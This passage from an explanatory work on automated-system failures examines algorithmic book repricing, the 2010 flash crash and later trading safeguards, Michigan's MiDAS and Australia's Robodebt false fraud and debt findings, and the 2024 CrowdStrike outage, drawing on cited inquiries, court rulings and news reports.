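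They found 543 such sellers, only 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed a price that often. When they required only 10 changes, the number rose to 918. The method may miss programs that follow something other than those three prices, and it may wrongly include an unusually diligent person. Best-sellers attract more competition than most products, so the figures do not represent Amazon as a whole.

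The study does show why sellers wanted the software. About 82% of Amazon's sales went through the "Buy Box", the purchase button on a product's page, which Amazon assigns to one seller at a time. A low price was the best predictor of who got it, and sellers who used algorithms got it more often than others. The lowest price was also significantly more volatile for products that had algorithmic sellers.

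Later evidence suggests that automatic repricing is common. A 2017 European Union inquiry found that most online retailers used algorithms to monitor competitors' prices, and that about two-thirds of them automatically adjusted their own prices in response, according to Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020). *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) surveyed the firms that sell repricing tools and found products ranging from fixed rules, like those behind the fly book, to AI that learns its own pricing strategy.

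During Chen and colleagues' study, the price-matching tool Amazon offered other sellers changed a price once and then stopped. Amazon now gives every professional seller a free tool that keeps repricing by a standing rule, as *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes. The seller sets a minimum and a maximum price, and the rule keeps the price between them. A sensible maximum set by either bordeebook or profnath would have stopped the fly book's price from climbing.

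Automatic repricing can raise or lower prices. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi followed about 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, and found both effects on the most prominent price. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) predicts that such programs can lower prices where shoppers find it hard to search. An economist may worry more about programs that keep prices slightly too high for years than about a $23.7 million book, because nobody would notice the small increase.

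### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

Feedback between automated systems can move prices much faster than the two booksellers' loop, which took a day to complete each cycle. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, feedback among trading programs helped send US share prices down by 5 to 6% in a few minutes, and they recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, jointly investigated this "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

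Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but MarketWatch reported that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not disrupted the market intentionally.

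The company used a program that was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had used both people and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

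Selling in proportion to volume is usually prudent, because a busy market tends to have many buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first to buy the contracts. They avoid holding many at once, so they soon resold them, often to each other, and every resale added to the volume. Suppose the market trades 50,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If the traders then resell the same contracts to each other faster and the volume doubles, the program sells 9,000, even though there are no new buyers.

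This loop also has a multiplier, in simplified form. If each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times, counting the first sale, it adds *k* to the volume and causes the program to sell 0.09 × *k* more. The selling sustains itself once *k* exceeds about 11. Nobody knows the value of *k*, but traders were certainly reselling contracts rather than holding them. In the last 14 seconds before trading stopped, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

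The E-mini lost about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Unfilled buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was designed to do so when waiting orders would otherwise push the price more than six index points, or about 0.6%, in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carried out none of them. It then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning. The price stabilised and began to rise.

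The fund company's program continued until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast. Prices fell during the slower selling and recovered during the faster selling, so the pace of its selling cannot explain the crash by itself. The number of people who wanted to buy also mattered.

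### When every firm pauses separately

The pause came too late for individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped automatically after a sudden price move so that a person could assess the situation. Staff had to judge whether their data were wrong, how much they could afford to lose and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market, while others switched to trading by hand and could follow only some of their shares.

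Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, and an example of the human review that Knight lacked. But so many firms stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Firms with a duty to quote prices had often met it with "stub quotes", offers to buy for a penny or to sell for $100,000 that nobody expected to be used. When investors' programs and standing orders sold at whatever price was available, that price was sometimes a penny. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

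The sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents helps explain the speed of the flash crash. Perrow calls a system tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. He calls it interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that people did not plan and cannot easily follow at the time. *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, by Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall in Nautilus, applies both ideas to the stock market. Trading firms relied on similar data, assumptions and safety checks, so a fall in one price could make many of them act together within seconds. The fly book was loosely coupled by comparison, since its price affected one other price, once a day.

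Even then, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not. Firms later told the regulators that they had been less willing to trade because they did not know which trades would stand. The prospect of cancellations may therefore have made the crash slightly worse.

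### Who or what caused it

The regulators blamed the combination of a nervous market and a large sale by a program that ignored price. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that such a sale was too small or too common to explain such a rare event. According to the joint report, only two sales in the previous 12 months had been as large, one of them by the same company, which partly answers the objection. But those sales had not crashed the market, so the size of the order was not enough to cause the crash by itself.

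In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the role of high-frequency traders, using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. These traders' buying and selling followed prices in much the same way during the crash as on the previous three days, so a sudden change in their behaviour was probably not the cause. But the traders who make a living by buying and reselling within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. These findings support the joint report, but not entirely independently, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the study.

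Other researchers focus on different parts of the afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Easley and colleagues, which found that order patterns were abnormal for hours before the crash, and one by Menkveld and Yueshen, which argues that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. The data company Nanex argued that the fund company's program had only made offers and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were for immediate sale at the market price.

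Five years after the crash, US authorities put forward a further cause. The CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from the UK, of "spoofing", or misleading other traders by placing orders he meant to cancel. His program allegedly kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the current price, where others could see them but were unlikely to accept them. On 6 May it had run for over two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million of such orders putting downward pressure on the price. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement as saying that Sarao was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash.

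Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. According to the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and the agency sought more than $38 million from him in the settlement. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government find other market cheats, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

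Sarao's plea establishes only that he moved the price that day. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether he caused the crash, using a record of E-mini orders accurate to the millisecond. They found many sell orders well away from the current price in the hour before the crash, as the prosecutors said, but orders at that distance had little or no relationship to what prices did next. The researchers concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, though they could not rule out that some firm's program had reacted to the orders. Sarao's program also ran on more than 400 days over five years, according to the CFTC, and the market crashed like this on only one of them.

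Aldrich and colleagues are less sure about what ended the fall. Reports of trades in the index-tracking fund began arriving late around the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system labelled the reports as delayed, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders had withdrawn because they could not trust their data, and returned once they could see which prices were old. If so, the pause may have been only part of the remedy. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the joint report did not treat data delays as the main cause.

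The Nautilus article dismisses the search for a single culprit. It compares the market to a pile of sand, where one more grain usually does nothing but occasionally starts an avalanche, and the grain that does so is no different from the rest. This fits the fact that large sales and spoofing were both present on many quiet days. But the comparison is of limited use to a firm selling shares, which cannot tell how unstable the market is but can give its program a lowest acceptable price. The joint report's account is the best supported, and a price limit is the most practical lesson from it.

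### Price bands and halts

US exchanges already had circuit breakers that could halt the whole market, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. In June 2010, the SEC approved new ones for individual shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges stopped trading it for five minutes. In September, the SEC extended this to more shares and some funds, and approved clearer rules on cancelling trades. It adopted the Market Access Rule for brokers in November.

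A halt of this kind begins after the price has moved. In 2012, the SEC approved a scheme called "limit up-limit down", which instead forbids trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40 and the band is 5%, for example, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. Accenture's shares could not have sold for a penny under this rule. If trading cannot continue within the band, the exchanges halt it for five minutes.

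The scheme faced a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent share prices sharply lower at the opening. SEC staff studied the day in a research note, partly to see how the new safeguards had worked, according to the introduction reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

There were 1,278 trading halts that day. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all of them to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange, but this is probably a mistake. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reports more than 1,000 halts in those products, and an estimate in Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* attributes about 85% of the day's halts, or about 1,090, to such funds. By either count, these products were halted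 at least three times each on average, so a five-minute halt was often too short for their prices to settle.

Funds are especially vulnerable to halts. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They cannot do this safely if some of those shares have not opened or are halted. That morning, some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The SEC's staff blamed the exchanges' opening procedures, some of the trading rules and investors' "market orders" for making matters worse. Market orders sell at whatever price is available, as the fund company's program had done in 2010.

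The 2010 halt was much simpler because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange. A single pause stopped everyone at once, and everyone returned to the same auction five seconds later. In 2015, the bands stopped and restarted hundreds of linked securities separately, so a trader who needed two prices might have only one. The trading firms' separate safety pauses had a similar effect in 2010. After the 2015 halts, regulators and exchanges began discussing how to adjust the safeguards they had adopted after the flash crash.

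## False fraud findings and debts: Michigan and Australia

From 2013 to 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused unemployed people of fraud, and the state later withdrew about 44,000 of the findings. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt demanded money from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. A share price of one cent is obviously wrong, but a letter demanding $4,000 looks the same whether or not the recipient owes the money. Stock market errors usually came to light within minutes or hours, while these lasted for years, largely because each recipient had to prove their own letter wrong.

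### How Michigan's system found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. The agency had a reasonable case for automating. Some people do claim benefits while they are working, and a computer can compare far more claims with employers' wage records than staff can. But MiDAS also decided what a mismatch meant:

1. The program compared what a claimant had reported with what employers had reported.
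2. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information.
3. If the person did not answer within ten days, or chose an answer that the program treated as grounds for disqualification, it recorded a finding of fraud.
4. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times their value. If the person did not pay, the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

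Under the highest penalty, a person who had received $1,000 in benefits owed $5,000 before interest. Northern Express describes a woman who collected benefits while underemployed in 2013. She learned of her case when a bill for almost $9,000 arrived in the mail, and the agency later cleared her.

The third step treated a failure to answer as evidence of fraud. But the program could not distinguish people who were hiding something from people who had stopped checking their unemployment account after finding work, had moved, or didn't understand the question.

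An appeal could correct the mistake, but only if the person knew about the finding in time. The state's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also reported that appeals had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this figure alone does not show that unappealed findings were wrong as often.

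Some of the errors occurred because the $47 million system had trouble importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* attributes this finding to records that the Detroit Free Press obtained under the state's freedom of information law.

Averaging wages also caused errors. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but the agency paid benefits by the week. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in January, loses her job and claims benefits in February and March. Her wages average $500 a week over the quarter's 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked during the weeks when she claimed to be unemployed.

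### What the state found when it checked

In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases by itself. The following year it reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, then called for a review of all the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

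The final results appeared in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The agency gave the number of cases in each group and the percentage it reversed, from which the other counts follow approximately:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed | Upheld |
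|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 34,200 (85%) | 6,000 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 9,900 (44%) | 12,700 |
| Total | 62,784 | 44,100 (70%) | 18,700 |

These figures are for cases, and some people had more than one. A reversal means only that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but would not have had to pay a penalty several times as large.

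In the table, the error rate for cases with an investigator is about half the rate for software-only cases, but this difference may partly reflect which cases investigators received. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. MiDAS started all of them and referred only some to an investigator. If the cases it kept were mostly unanswered questionnaires, they contained less evidence of fraud, and the software-only findings would have been wrong more often even if investigators contributed nothing. If it referred mainly the difficult cases, the investigators helped more than the table suggests.

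The line between the groups is also unclear. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) described roughly 28,000 cases as having "some level of staff involvement". Three months later, the agency counted only 22,589 as referred to an investigator. Staff may have been involved in some cases without investigating them.

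Investigators were a weak safeguard, even on the generous assumption that they caused the whole difference in error rates. If they had handled all 40,195 software-only cases at a 44% error rate, they would still have made about 17,700 false findings, about 16,500 fewer than the software made.

Investigators often worked from the same misleading evidence as the program. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of these reversals, it had originally averaged the person's quarterly wages into a weekly figure. An investigator who accepted that figure was much like the officers of the Royal Majesty, who plotted the ship's course by copying positions from the faulty receiver. Marking cases as suspected fraud before investigators saw them may also have encouraged automation bias. To find the error, an investigator had to ask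 the employer which weeks the person had worked.

### Refunds and lawsuits

The agency promised refunds of $20.8 million. It had already settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says the agreement made permanent the changes introduced after August 2015. From then on, trained staff had to make any finding of fraud.

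A separate class action in the state courts took longer. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the agency for taking their property without due process. The state settled for $20 million that autumn, seven years after the automated findings ended. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency later chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. It describes the old system as designed to operate without human oversight.

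### Australia's case for automation

Australia's Department of Human Services paid unemployment, student and other benefits through its Centrelink offices. For years it had compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year, staff reviewed about 20,000 cases with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

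But the tax data contained far more discrepancies than staff could review. The department identified 866,857 possible overpayments in the three financial years from July 2010 to June 2013. At 20,000 a year, officers would have needed 43 years to look at them all. In 2015 the government expected an automated process to recover about A$1.1 billion from these cases, or roughly A$1,300 per case. (The remaining amounts for Australia are also in Australian dollars.)

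The government also argued that it had a duty to recover taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. Few people would object to that aim, and a discrepancy is a sensible reason to look more closely. But *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a reprint of the overview from the later public inquiry, points out that a discrepancy did not prove an overpayment. Staff had already reviewed the largest discrepancies for those years, and had probably recovered most of the money.

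### Income averaging

Australian law based each benefit payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total for the year, or for a period of employment stated by the employer. Robodebt divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses his job. He receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight from January to June and truthfully reports no income. His wages for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June, come to $26,000. Divided by 26 fortnights, this is $1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume that a recipient can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar:

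| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | $2,000 | $0 |
| Wages after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on his actual wages | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged wages | $0 | $125 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $5,525, although he owes nothing. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to $6,077.50, or 85% of everything he received.

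In this example, the employer reported the correct wages and the man reported the correct income. The figures differ because he had no reason to tell Centrelink about his wages for months when he was not claiming a benefit.

If the employer had stated that he worked from July to December, averaging over those months would have given the correct $2,000 a fortnight and no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even with exact dates, averaging misstates the income of anyone whose hours vary. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data for the inquiry, found that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings. Whiteford also noted in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic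 year and the tax year do not coincide.

The department had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their real income. Robodebt applied it automatically whenever the recipient did not supply better income information.

### Moving the burden of proof

The scheme began with pilots in 2015, and its online version went into full operation in September 2016. Recipients were sent a letter about the discrepancy and had to explain it on a website. If a recipient did not respond, the system averaged the income and raised a debt. It then recovered the money from later benefits or tax refunds, or passed the debt to collectors.

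A truthful answer could produce the same result. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and how much they had earned. The man in the example could correctly confirm that he had earned $26,000, and the system would then average that amount. People were not warned that the system would average the figure they confirmed.

To avoid the debt, recipients had to show what they had earned each fortnight, sometimes five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people were reluctant to tell a former employer that they had claimed benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to demand these records itself. Instead, the department passed the work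 of checking to people with less time, less money and no power to make an employer answer.

The department sent letters to the last address it held or to an online government account, though some people had not received a benefit for years, so many never knew they had been asked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

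The department deliberately reduced contact with staff because the savings depended on it. Its designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and managers told officers to send callers back to the website. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts. The system was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as staff had previously reviewed in a year.

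Bringing staff back would not have been enough. In 2015 the department also ran a version in which officers did the processing, but they still relied on the tax data if the recipient did not respond. The old reviews were safer mainly because an officer had to find out what the recipient had earned before demanding money.

### The warnings

Knight Capital's staff had less than an hour and a half to notice a warning before the market opened. The Australian government had almost five years:

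| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | A proposal went to Cabinet in March 2015 that did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| December 2016 | Welfare groups and journalists reported false debts | Ministers defended the scheme and criticised people who complained |
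| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | Officials gave a false explanation of the 2014 advice, and the Ombudsman found in April that the scheme complied with the law |
| During the scheme | A tribunal that reviews government decisions repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt | The department continued to use it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law | The government abandoned debts based only on averaging in November |

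The law required the department to use actual fortnightly income, and the first lawyers to examine the proposal noticed that averaging conflicted with this. To make averaging lawful, Parliament would have had to change the basis of benefits that people had already received, which would have been unpopular.

The reviews in 2015 and 2017 failed partly because officials misled the reviewers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in that second department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission called both acts serious corrupt conduct, but said there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute. It cleared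 four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as Minister for Social Services and later became prime minister.

The tribunal could set aside the debt of the person who appealed, but the department kept raising debts against others in the same way. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the tribunal's first level ruled against averaging many times, but people who received a letter could not easily learn that somebody else had won. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing significant decisions of this kind and sending them to senior officials. A rule that a tribunal has rejected several times needs attention even if each case involves only a few thousand dollars.

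### The findings and the settlements

A new government set up the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, in August 2022. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when the harm became apparent. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the proposal no longer included the need for a new law.

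Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that the evidence showed very little fraud in the welfare system. She was also dismayed that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, provides the best figures for the size of Robodebt. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,100 each. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

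The government cancelled the debts and promised to refund what it had collected. In 2021 it settled a class action for a further $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, including evidence that officials might have known the scheme was unlawful. Two claimants sought to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to a new one, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $548.5 million:

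- $475 million in compensation
- up to $60 million to administer the payments
- up to $13.5 million in legal costs

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered, so the compensation comes to about $3,800 each before deductions. The court awarded $35 million of it to the company that funded part of the litigation. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the funder has taken the matter to an appeals court.

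People from whom the government wrongly collected money can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who received an unlawful debt but paid nothing can get $1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Anyone who claims more must submit evidence for an individual assessment. Some people therefore have to prove how a false debt harmed them a decade ago. One person objected that people in hardship at the time had often been unable to seek medical help or keep records. The judge accepted the arrangement because the money is limited and assessing every claim individually would be slow and expensive.

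The law firm Gordon Legal represented the claimants and now administers the settlement. According to Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, the firm expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin the individual payments in mid-2028. For someone who received a letter in 2016 about wages from 2011, the matter may therefore not end until 2028, 12 years after the letter.

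SBS News puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. This matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes about $1 billion that the government demanded but never received. Refunds and settlements come to about $1.4 billion, and over half of that is money the government had taken from recipients. Even by this lower estimate, the scheme did not save money as intended.

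### Why nothing sounded an alarm

Both systems contained software faults. Those in Robodebt sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and counted the same wages twice when the system failed to match an employer's name. Repairing every fault would not have stopped the program from averaging income or demanding payment from people who did not reply, because its designers had specified both. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", with rules that stayed in place until a person changed them.

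At Knight Capital, the router bought shares nobody had ordered, and a program could have detected this by comparing the total bought with the total ordered. A similar check of Robodebt would have found no error, because the debts matched the averaging formula. Only a comparison with the person's actual pay would have shown the error, and the scheme saved money by not obtaining that information.

The errors could look like success in the agencies' own figures. MIRS News Service reports that the Michigan agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. A manager could have read this growth as evidence that the state was catching more cheats. In Australia, if someone paid a false debt to avoid trouble, the payment would have appeared in the accounts as a recovered overpayment.

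Once the systems were running, errors therefore came to light mainly through complaints from the people accused. This was slow, because people had to learn of the accusation, suspect that it was wrong and find somebody who would listen. The complaints were also easy to dismiss, because an agency that accuses people of fraud expects some of them to deny it, and innocent people's denials sound much like guilty people's.

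The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language when they use automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. These measures would help outsiders find a bad rule, but the tribunal's decisions showed that the agency must also be willing to change it.

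The agencies could have found the problem themselves with little work. Because 85% of the findings that Michigan's software made alone were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 errors. Staff could have checked such a sample in the system's first month by asking employers which weeks each person had worked.

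## Faulty changes sent everywhere at once: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Amazon Web Services in 2025

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. CrowdStrike might have found the fault by testing the file on one computer, just as Michigan's agency could have found its error by checking about 20 cases. In October 2025, two automatic processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet, erased the address of a database that many other services relied on. At both companies, an automatic check had approved the change.

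### Why the file skipped the staged release

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that runs on each customer's computer and looks for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor other programs and is harder for an attacker to switch off. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, not just one program, as is usual with an error in an ordinary application.

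CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New program code went through a staged release, in which a change goes to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. CrowdStrike installed the new code on its own computers, then on early adopters' computers, and then offered it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

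The other type of update was a content file, which holds settings that determine what behaviour the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike's senior vice president Adam Meyers told a US House subcommittee in September 2024 that the company sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to all customers at once (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). He said the company had not treated the files as code because they contained only configuration information. But the sensor acts on its settings, so a bad content file can crash a computer just as bad code can.

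### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting mistake. In February 2024, the company released a version of the sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, channels that programs use to pass data to each other. The definition of the rules for detecting these attacks listed 21 fields of information about an event that a rule could test, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

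This did no harm as long as no rule checked the 21st value. The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April had a wildcard in that field, which matches any value, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July, the company sent out two more rules, one of which tested the 21st field for a specific pattern. The sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, so it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

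The company had several checks that could have caught the mismatch:

- A program called the Content Validator examined every content file before release. It compared the new rules with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and by that standard they were correct.
- The automated tests of the sensor used 12 fixed cases. The rules in all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test in March ran a rule on many types of Windows computer, but that rule accepted any value. CrowdStrike did not repeat the test for each later rule.

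According to the preliminary review, the company released the July file based on the March test, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and the earlier successful releases. None of these had tested the 21st field, where the new rule differed from the four earlier ones. Their success made the new rule look safer but provided no evidence about that field.

Meyers testified that the validator had been in place for more than a decade. At 10 files a day, it would have approved about 36,500 files in 10 years. One disastrous file in 36,500 is a very low error rate by most standards, but CrowdStrike had no further check to limit the damage from that file. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that the company had relied on the validator instead of testing how such updates behaved on real machines.

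### Seventy-eight minutes online, ten days of repairs

The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Computers switched off or offline during that time were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. That averages about 109,000 for every minute the file was available. The effects were widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran essential services. At the House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

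Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the ones that had crashed. The sensor starts early in the Windows startup process, so many of these computers crashed again before they could download a corrected file. GeekWire reported that, at first, somebody had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. A congressman from Mississippi noted that a rural office might wait days for a technician.

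CrowdStrike then provided a USB drive that deleted the file automatically, and on 22 July it introduced a repair that did not require visiting the machine. The next day, it added the file to its list of known bad files, which allowed some machines with a good network connection to recover by themselves. By 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were back online. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was essentially complete after 10 days.

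### Whether security updates can wait

CrowdStrike had a serious reason for sending content files to everyone at once. When it detects a new attack on one customer, it can use that information to protect the rest, but only if the update reaches them before the attacker does. Meyers told the subcommittee that threats sometimes change from minute to minute, and that attackers who break into one computer are moving to others faster than before.

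Swalwell had said in his opening statement, before Meyers testified, that "speed cannot come at the cost of operability", since a security product is no use if it disables the computer. This is true but does not settle how long an update should wait. A more specific answer to Meyers is that some updates are less urgent than others. The July file was meant to gather data on *possible* new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm. A test on one of CrowdStrike's own computers would have revealed the fault even sooner, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of the relevant kind of event.

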